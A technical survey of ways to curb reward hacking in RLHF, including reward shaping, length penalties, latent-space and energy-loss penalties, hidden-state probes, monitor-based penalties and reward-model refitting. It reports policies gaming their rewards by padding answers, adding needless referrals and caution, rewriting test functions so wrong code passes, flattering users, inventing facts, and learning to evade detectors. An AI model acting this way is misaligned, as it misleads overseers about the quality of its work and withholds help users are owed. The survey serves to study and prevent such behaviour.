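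They tested the transformation with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using 220-million-parameter reward models and a small PaLM 2 policy. The reference score for helpfulness was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was the score of a stock refusal. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model.

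The trained policies also relied less on two shortcuts. With the raw reward, the helpful policy had learned to write lists and the harmless one to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both habits were much rarer with the transformed reward, although nobody had identified them to the reward model or changed how it scored them. This evidence that the policy's text changed doesn't depend on a judge. In an ablation on helpfulness, centring alone had no effect, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward.

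The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards for different qualities add up. If one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, their raw scores have almost the same sum. With log-sigmoid rewards, the sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and the balanced response's product is 1.8 times as large (0.81 versus 0.446). The product equals the probability of beating the reference on both qualities only if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response.

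### The bounded sigmoid reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference responses. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR), because the result is the reward model's probability that the policy's response beats the reference. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one epoch, and DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the starting model. The win rates are adjusted for length.

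| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Mean length | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| ODIN's quality head | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
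| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward ruined the policy, which in one example wrote incoherent text stuffed with technical terms, so the comparison mostly measures which methods prevent a collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint, though it lets a developer stop training at almost any point after the reward levels off and still have a good policy. ODIN's result conflicts with the gains its developers measured, so its success may depend on the training setup.

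Clipping probably failed because its limits move with the running mean, so the upper limit rises as the policy's scores rise. Fixed upper limits on the raw score did reduce reward hacking in a separate test.

Part of PAR's benefit may come from the size of the reward rather than the shape of the curve. Squeezing rewards into the range from 0 to 1 makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Rescaling rewards using the running minimum and maximum, which involves no curve, came second. With the raw reward, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. But the curve seems to matter in longer runs, because in a second epoch the win rate fell with the rescaled reward and with WARM but held up with PAR.

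The main comparison used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which is low enough that even small differences in reward matter. Raw scores of 6 and 12 differ by only 0.018 after reshaping, but in the optimal policy that gap would still multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^(0.018/0.005), or about 36. Saturation slows the policy's move toward extreme scores, but a policy trained long enough with a weak KL penalty can still reach them.

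High scores were also poor guides to quality. The reward model's preference for the policy's response tracked the judge's win rate up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, but the relationship weakened beyond that. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum, so PAR keeps rewarding score increases that indicate little about quality. Fu and colleagues leave open how fast the reward should flatten.

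They attribute much of the improvement to PPO's critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly and so produces unstable advantages. In a second set of experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with raw rewards drove the win rates of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy to zero, while PAR stayed stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy did not collapse with either reward. To check the AI judge used there, two of the researchers each rated 200 comparisons from a PAR run. Their ratings gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

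PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR. For Qwen, the win rate ended slightly higher with raw rewards (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). The sigmoid still changes GRPO's advantages when a group contains a range of scores. If the raw scores are 3, 6 and 12, the sigmoid raises the middle response's advantage from −0.27 to +0.63. In a group of two, however, GRPO's rescaling cancels the sigmoid's effect.

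### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The theoretical case for bounding the reward concerns rare, very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches that average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays within the limit.

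In the proof, the policy moves a little probability to extreme scores. It can gain about c points on average by raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t. The table gives the resulting KL divergence in nats for c = 10, when the starting probability of exceeding t is t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
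| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get its 10 points from ever rarer and more extreme responses while the rest of its responses hardly change and its KL divergence from the starting policy approaches zero. If true quality is light-tailed, so that only the reward model's errors produce extreme scores, average quality ends up no better than the starting policy's. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the divergence is too small to penalize much.

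Bounding each response's reward prevents a small KL divergence from producing a large rise in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the rise to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats can raise the average by at most 0.035. The bound has to be applied before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score does not solve the problem.

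The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF, but not that errors are independent of quality. It shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO or GRPO would find them. The opposite result, that quality can rise without limit under a KL penalty, requires errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate the independence assumption.

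They found little sign of heavy tails in practice. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably has another cause, such as errors that grow as quality falls. For current reward models, the poor calibration of high scores is a better reason than the theorem to flatten the reward.

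*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead proposes changing the penalty from KL divergence to a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes moving probability to rare responses. It proves that this change rules out unbounded gains for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Length penalties

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount per character or token:

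r′ = r − α · length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a common length penalty, α = 0.001 per character, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 extra characters. That is a large penalty for some reward models and almost nothing for others. In tests that used reward models to rank language models, the penalty usually improved the ranking, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's.

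Fu and colleagues penalize only length above a limit, and they subtract the penalty before applying the sigmoid. If a response scores 12 and the reference scores 2, a 3-point penalty subtracted before the sigmoid lowers the reward by only 0.0009, whereas the same penalty subtracted afterward would lower it by the full 3 points.

A fixed penalty also discourages long answers to prompts that need them. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version for tasks with checkable answers, in which a correct response earns

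1 − α σ((length − m) / s)

and a wrong one earns nothing. Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, so a hard problem doesn't incur a penalty merely for needing a long solution.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales each response's reward by its length relative to its group instead of subtracting a penalty. In RLHF with ordinary GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy's average response on Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the rescaled reward, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A developer who multiplies rewards this way has to keep them positive, because halving a reward of −4 raises it to −2.

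Strict length limits can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. *DLER* (2025), a study of length penalties for reasoning models, found that for many prompts, all 16 responses exceeded the limit and earned zero reward. It discarded those prompts and sampled others.

*Cliff* (2026) shows that when GRPO rewards only correctness, it lengthens responses if the correct ones in a group are longer than the incorrect ones, and shortens them if the correct ones are shorter. Longer responses therefore don't prove that the reward favours length.

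### Calibration across prompts and within them

Huang and colleagues estimate the length bias from the scores instead of choosing α by hand. They assume that a score is the sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length. Using a weighted regression around each length, they fit a smooth curve of score against length to many responses, then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its score. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

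The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality, so any trend in the scores with length must be bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions this assumption.

Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.209. Combining the two methods raised average benchmark accuracy by 3.11 points. In policies trained with DPO, calibrated labels, compared with uncalibrated ones, raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. These gains, like RRM's under DPO, may not carry over to online RLHF.

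Online training exposes a further weakness, because the curve pools responses to different prompts while the policy update compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 100 | 1.0 |
| Short question | 200 | 2.0 |
| Essay request | 300 | 0.5 |
| Essay request | 400 | 1.5 |

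A straight line fitted to all four points is flat, so calibrating with it changes nothing. The longer response to each prompt still scores a full point higher, and the policy learns to write more. Calibration can also add a length bias. If both answers to the short question score 1 and both essays score 2, the line rises by 0.4 per 100 words. Subtracting it penalises the longer response to each prompt, even though the reward model scored both responses equally. Fein and colleagues saw the first problem when they compared this kind of calibration with a probe.

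Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the lengths before fitting the line fixes both examples. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) directly tests for the remaining bias by sampling 50 responses to each prompt, ranking them by reward, and averaging the length at each rank across prompts. If the top ranks are longer, the policy can still raise its reward by padding, unless the longer answers really are better.

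### Wrong rankings, saturation and stale references

No increasing function of a single score can correct a wrong ranking. If a verbose, wrong answer scores 6, a concise, correct one scores 3, and the reference scores 2, the sigmoid gives the two answers 0.982 and 0.731, and the policy still learns to prefer the wrong one. The function can, however, change how much a bias adds to the reward at different levels of quality. If the reward model adds one point for a list, the log-sigmoid turns that point into a gain of 0.97 for a response four points below the reference, 0.38 for one level with it, and 0.01 for one four points above, so it weakens the shortcut mainly in responses that are already good. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so this effect can appear only in a trained policy.

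Flattening high rewards also removes real differences between good responses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which steered generation without training the policy, found that a hard cap reduced reward hacking but treated excellent and merely acceptable responses alike, and sometimes did worse than the original reward. Razin and colleagues showed that losing reward variance can also slow learning when the policy is trained.

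Saturation becomes more common as the policy improves, because the reference scores usually come from the starting policy. If the policy's typical score rises from the reference level to five points above it, the sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 to 0.0066. *InfAlign* (2024), which converts each score to its quantile among the reference policy's responses, has the same limit because a response that beats nearly all of them already has a reward close to 1.

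A higher reference, such as the 85th percentile that Wang and colleagues used, delays saturation. A developer can also sample new reference responses from the current policy, which restores the slope but also renews the incentive to exploit the reward model. If the policy has already learned to pad its answers, its next answers have to outscore padded ones.

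## Adding penalties based on internal signals

A developer can compute a penalty from the hidden states of a network that has read or written the response, and subtract it from the score before the trainer computes advantages. Unlike any transformation of the score, this penalty can separate two responses with the same score.

The hidden states can come from the reward model or from the policy. If the reward model's weights stay fixed, its hidden states depend only on the text. The policy's hidden states also depend on its current weights, so the same response can get a different penalty later in the run. In both cases, the trainer treats the penalty as a plain number, like the score. The update makes responses with low penalties more probable, and any change in how the policy represents a given text is a side effect.

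### InfoRM's bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take their penalty from the reward model. Their method, InfoRM, first limits how much information about a response can reach the score. An encoder turns the last hidden state into K pairs of numbers, a mean a_k and a standard deviation b_k. The model then draws a random value for each coordinate,

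s_k = a_k + b_k ε_k, with ε_k from a standard normal distribution

and a small network g, the decoder, computes the score from s. The loss on one comparison is

L = −log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + λ (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

where each KL term measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution:

KL = ½ Σ_k (a_k² + b_k² − 1 − log b_k²)

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 2.3λ.

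This pressure removes information that doesn't help to predict the labels, so, like CausalRM's loss, it doesn't treat length as irrelevant if annotators favour long answers. But Miao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy wrote substantially shorter responses when trained with InfoRM than with a standard reward model.

### A penalty on unusual responses

To build the penalty, the developer passes responses from the starting policy through InfoRM and records the mean c and covariance matrix S of their latent vectors s. The penalty on a new response is its Mahalanobis distance from this cluster:

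D(s) = √[(s − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − c)]

r′ = r − γ D(s)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the centre of a cluster, in units of the cluster's spread in that direction. If the starting responses have uncorrelated standard deviations of 2 along one latent axis and 0.5 along another, a response 2 units from the centre has a distance of 1 along the first axis or 4 along the second.

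The penalty applies to good responses that depart from the cluster as well as bad ones. If the decoder were linear, a response scoring k standard deviations above the starting policy's average would have a distance of at least k, so any large improvement in the score would be penalized. The method relies on exploitative responses being much further from the cluster than good ones.

As a check on this, GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. Across the four trained policies, the labelled responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate the two groups clearly.

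The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of outputs in both orders. The table compares InfoRM plus the latent penalty with InfoRM alone and with InfoRM plus a KL penalty, to isolate the latent penalty's effect. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Policy | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
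|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

On helpfulness prompts, the latent penalty adds little to InfoRM, while a KL penalty makes the policy clearly worse. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking late in training. The latent penalty helps more on these prompts, but it is only slightly better than a KL penalty. For two of the four policies, InfoRM without a penalty did worse on these prompts than a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

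The gains may not carry over to other tasks, given how badly InfoRM did in the CausalRM study's mathematics experiment. GPT-4 both labelled the reward hacking and judged the policies here, so any systematic error in its judgment would affect both results.

To use this penalty, a developer must first train the reward model with the bottleneck. When Miao and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a standard reward model, the responses were more dispersed than in InfoRM's, and outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking. They conclude that the penalty applies only in InfoRM's latent space. Adding a distance penalty to a public reward model could therefore penalize unusual but good answers and miss exploitative ones.

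### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

An overlapping team, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, take a penalty from the policy instead. They define the energy of a hidden state as its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss is the amount by which this norm shrinks across the policy's final layer, averaged over the tokens of the response:

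ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

If the layer receives (3, −2, 1) and outputs (1, −1, 2), the energy falls from 6 to 4 and the loss is 2. "Energy" here is unrelated to energy in physics.

Energy loss rose during PPO in all the policies they studied, and rose most for responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, subtracts the change from the reward:

r′ = r − η |ΔE_start − ΔE_current|

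The team computes ΔE_start once for each prompt from the starting policy and stores it. Suppose it is 2.0 for some prompt, and η is 1. A response with a score of 4 and an energy loss of 2.5 receives 3.5, while one with a score of 6 and an energy loss of 5.0 receives 3.0, so the penalty reverses their order. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also discourages an energy loss below the starting level.

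The theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. The team proves an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. They argue that higher energy loss lowers this bound as long as ΔE stays below −α, and they leave the other case open. But by definition −α is the average energy loss, so the expectation in the bound is simply the variance of ΔE. If every response's energy loss rose by the same amount, the bound wouldn't move. The more useful evidence is their measurement that responses with excessive energy loss depended less on their context.

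The team compared EPPO with PPO with a KL penalty and PPO with a length penalty, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won and lost.

| Policy | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless | Length penalty, helpful | Length penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 69 / 9 | 52 / 18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49 / 22 | 56 / 21 | 54 / 20 | 39 / 25 |
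| Mistral-7B | 38 / 26 | 36 / 34 | 45 / 23 | 47 / 26 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59 / 12 | 46 / 23 | 66 / 10 | 54 / 18 |

EPPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, though Mistral's result against the KL penalty on harmlessness prompts was nearly a tie. During training, the policies with a length penalty improved and then declined, which the team attributes to habits that length doesn't measure, such as excessive caution. The KL penalty prevented the decline but limited the improvement.

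With Llama3-8B, EPPO also beat InfoRM on helpfulness prompts by 40% to 21%. InfoRM with the energy penalty beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%, so the two methods seem to address partly different problems. That comparison used the original InfoRM, which did not yet include the latent penalty.

EPPO works with any reward model, including one on a remote server, but the trainer has to read the policy's final layer. R2M, covered in the next section, also uses the policy's hidden states, but feeds them into the reward model instead of using them to compute a penalty.

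### Probe rewards for unsupported claims

Energy loss is a general warning sign. A probe can target a specific behaviour, provided the developer has labelled examples of it. In Fein and colleagues' work, a probe marks a direction to remove from the reward model, but its output can also serve as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes this way to reduce factual errors in the long answers of Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their pipeline has four steps:

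1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is unsupported.
2. When that probability is high, the policy receives the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward multiplies this score by the base model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.
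4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy for 360 steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. Using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the base model, not those of the policy being trained. The reward therefore depends only on the text, as it would with a reward model. Prasad and colleagues found this effective in their runs but caution that it might not remain so under further optimisation.

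The main result is a 58% reduction in unsupported claims, but only 10 of the 58 points come from the policy making fewer such claims by itself. Another 35 come from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while the policy is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 come from the claims that these retractions and corrections resolve. A developer who deployed the trained weights without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

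That 10% is still notable, because the reward scored only how the policy handled claims that the probes had flagged, not the original answers, and some of the effect carried over to ordinary writing. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, and the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

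### Discounting the advantage with a hidden-state score

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) use a direction in the policy's hidden states to lower the reward of suspicious responses. They trained small language models with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed all the tests earned another 3. But the models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, which let incorrect code earn the full 3.5 points.

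The "shortcut" direction was computed from pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence describes taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describes doing the task properly. The direction is the average difference in hidden states over 60 of the 80 pairs, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. Scores along this direction separated hacked from honest responses with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57.

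During training, they standardise the shortcut scores within each group to get a value z_i for every response. They then change the reward of any response with a positive z_i in one of two ways:

Additive: r′_i = r_i − α z_i

Multiplicative: r′_i = r_i (1 − α σ(z_i))

GRPO computes the advantages from these new rewards. The paper describes using the hidden state of the prompt's last token, but that state is the same for every response to a prompt, so every z_i would be zero. For the method to work, the score has to come from a token in the response.

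In the multiplicative form, α determines whether the penalty shrinks the reward or reverses its sign. For a hacked response with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. At α = 1, the response's reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 given for an honest failure. At α = 2, the reward falls to −1.62, compared with 1.5 under the additive form. This fits the experiments with Phi-4-mini, where the hack rate under the multiplicative form was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

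The table compares the methods at α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the tests writable, and correct solutions with the tests protected. "Suppression during generation" removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the policy writes its training responses. The judge is Claude 4.5 Haiku.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
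|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The additive form did worse than a judge that reads only the text, so access to hidden states isn't enough by itself, and how the penalty enters the reward also matters. Training with the tests protected from the start gave solution rates of 15.2% and 6.8%, so the multiplicative form recovered most of the lost ability.

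Standardising scores within each group means that some responses in every group score below average and keep their full reward, even when every response is hacked. It also penalises some responses when the whole group is honest, although this didn't noticeably reduce solution rates when the tests were protected.

All of these rewards came from running code, so the results apply to learned reward models only by analogy. With code, a response either rewrites the tests or doesn't, and the honest and hacked versions differ sharply. A learned reward model's preference for length or confidence affects every response to some degree, and no experiment here shows that a shortcut direction would identify the responses that exploit that preference.

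### Penalising flagged responses or excluding them

Once a detector flags a response, the developer can lower its reward or leave it out of the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) specifies both methods, using probes and judge models as detectors. By default, the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer and applies when the detector's score exceeds a threshold that flags 5% of honest validation responses. In a progressive version, the penalty grows with the score. Exclusion leaves flagged responses out of the group's mean and standard deviation and sets their policy-gradient loss to zero, but keeps their KL loss.

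Suppose a GRPO group contains two hacked responses and six honest failures. Hacking earns 3 points and failure earns 0. The detector flags one of the hacked responses and misses the other. The advantages are:

| Treatment of the flagged response | Missed hack | Flagged hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | +2.45 | none | −0.41 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 6 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

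With exclusion or the smaller penalty, the policy still learns to hack from the response the detector missed. If the detector catches a fraction q of hacked responses, hacking earns 3 − qP on average under a penalty P. This is below the reward for honest failure only when P exceeds 3/q. A penalty equal to the correctness reward is therefore too small if the detector misses any hacks, at least on problems the policy can't solve honestly. A larger penalty fixes this but makes each false alarm more harmful.

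Early experiments published in December 2025 compared penalising flagged responses with excluding them from the update. They used Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with writable tests, with three training runs per setting. With an error-free detector, the final hack rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under exclusion. Across all detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with penalties. Exclusion preserved slightly more coding ability at the same detector accuracy, since a false alarm removes a good response from the update but doesn't push the policy away from it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* extended the comparison of mitigations to medical conversations in which the reward partly favoured sycophancy.

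Training against a detector can teach a policy to evade it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that this happened more often with detectors that leak more learning signal, although those detectors also suppressed hacking better. The researchers used these findings to build new detectors for a medical chat environment, where the policy could gain reward through sycophancy, and a biography-writing environment, where it could do so by inventing facts. Across seeds, hack rates were between 70% and 100% with simple baselines and 0% with the new detectors. The researchers attribute the improvement to the detectors' design, so the result doesn't show whether penalties or exclusion work better.

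Including easier problems in the coding environment could also reduce hacking, and with it the need for a penalty, because the policy can earn reward honestly. Wu and Tang found that when they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still turned to hacking.

### What to monitor during training

A detector's accuracy on a validation set can overstate how well it works during training. Prasad and colleagues' probe for unsupported claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data. On fresh answers from the trained policy, it relied on another probe to find the claims. Together, the two probes caught 56% to 61% of unsupported claims, and 85% to 88% of their flags were correct. A developer has to label a random sample of recent responses, including some that the detector didn't flag, to get figures like these.

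The share of flagged responses is hard to interpret without such labels. If it falls, the behaviour may have become rarer or the detector may have stopped catching it. It can also stay level after the behaviour has almost disappeared. Suppose a detector flags 5% of honest responses and 80% of hacked ones. When 1% of responses are hacked, it flags nearly 6% of all responses, and only about one flag in seven is correct, so the penalty falls mostly on honest responses. If flagged responses are excluded, a high flag rate also leaves some groups with too few responses to give useful advantages.

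The developer also needs a measure of the behaviour that doesn't use the detector's signal. InfoRM tracks the proportion of responses whose latent distance would be improbable for the starting policy, at a significance level such as 1%. This proportion rose sharply as reward hacking appeared in runs with a standard reward model, and the paper suggests using it to decide when to stop training. But in a run that penalises the same distance, a low proportion shows mainly that the policy has reduced the penalty. Prasad and colleagues' evaluation has a milder version of this problem, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. The team also checked its verdicts by hand.

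Task quality has to be measured separately, since a policy can avoid a penalty by doing less. It could avoid unsupported claims by making no claims, or avoid hacking by submitting code that fails. Counting claims per answer, as Prasad and colleagues did, detects missing claims, and running the code against protected tests detects failing code.

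## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

The interventions covered so far leave the reward model's weights fixed once policy training begins. As the policy changes, the reward model increasingly has to score responses unlike those in its training data. A developer can address this by retraining the reward model during the run.

### Why a fixed reward model becomes less reliable

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces the problem to the reward model's training pairs. Training minimises the average loss on responses from the starting policy. No reward model matches human judgment exactly, and errors on responses that the starting policy rarely writes add little to that average, so training can leave them in place. Later in the run, the policy may write those responses often. Even unlimited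 data from the starting policy wouldn't fix this, because the reward model that best fits the old responses generally isn't the best fit for the new ones.

Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the starting policy writes 100 to 250 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards and ranks every pair of responses correctly. The policy learns to write more, and once all its responses exceed 300 words, the same line ranks every pair wrongly.

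*Cooper* (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy on mathematics problems. With the fixed model, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test set fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated model, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. Accuracy with the fixed model had been about the same before the drop, so updating the reward model helped mainly by preventing that drop.

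An edit to the reward model can stop working for the same reason. In the earlier head-editing example, length had a covariance of C = (1, 2) with the hidden state, and the edited head (2, −1) removed the covariance between score and length. Suppose that later in training, longer responses differ from shorter ones mainly in the first entry, so C becomes (2, 1). The edited score's covariance with length is now 3, compared with 7 for the original head, so the edited head has over 40% of the original's length bias. A test on the old responses would still show no bias.

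### Collecting new labels on current responses

The most direct remedy is to sample pairs from the current policy, ask people to label them, and refit the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that users review the failures found in a reward model and add them to its training data, but warned that this might require an unaffordable amount of data.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of refitting the reward model with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The team then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

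Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far gave the highest gold scores. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still did much better than a single round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. These two options gave each proxy no more labels than the first proxy had, so the benefit didn't come only from more data. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

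### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by making the old ones count differently. They multiply the loss on each old pair by

w = [π_now(y_chosen | x) π_now(y_rejected | x)] / [π_start(y_chosen | x) π_start(y_rejected | x)]

A pair that the current policy is more likely to generate gets more weight. With exact weights, the expected loss equals the loss on labelled pairs from the current policy. But exact weights are unusable for long text because a single pair can dominate the fit. If every token in two 100-token responses becomes 10% more probable, the pair's weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

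The team therefore capped the ratio and raised it to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable still has a weight of about 0.90. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model, made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's critic and optimiser.

A 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way to summarise Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On chatbot prompts, the gains after three stages were only about 3 points. The same gold reward model labelled the data and judged the results, but Ackermann and colleagues also found a gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when they used GPT-4.1 nano for both.

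In a single-seed ablation, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't require the weights. Part of the remaining gain may come from replacing one reward model with another whose errors differ by chance, since the team didn't test refitting with equal weights.

Reweighting also can't add information that the old pairs lack. If the starting policy never invented a citation, reweighting its responses won't teach the reward model to penalise invented citations. The method requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it, which developers often can't compute for public preference datasets.

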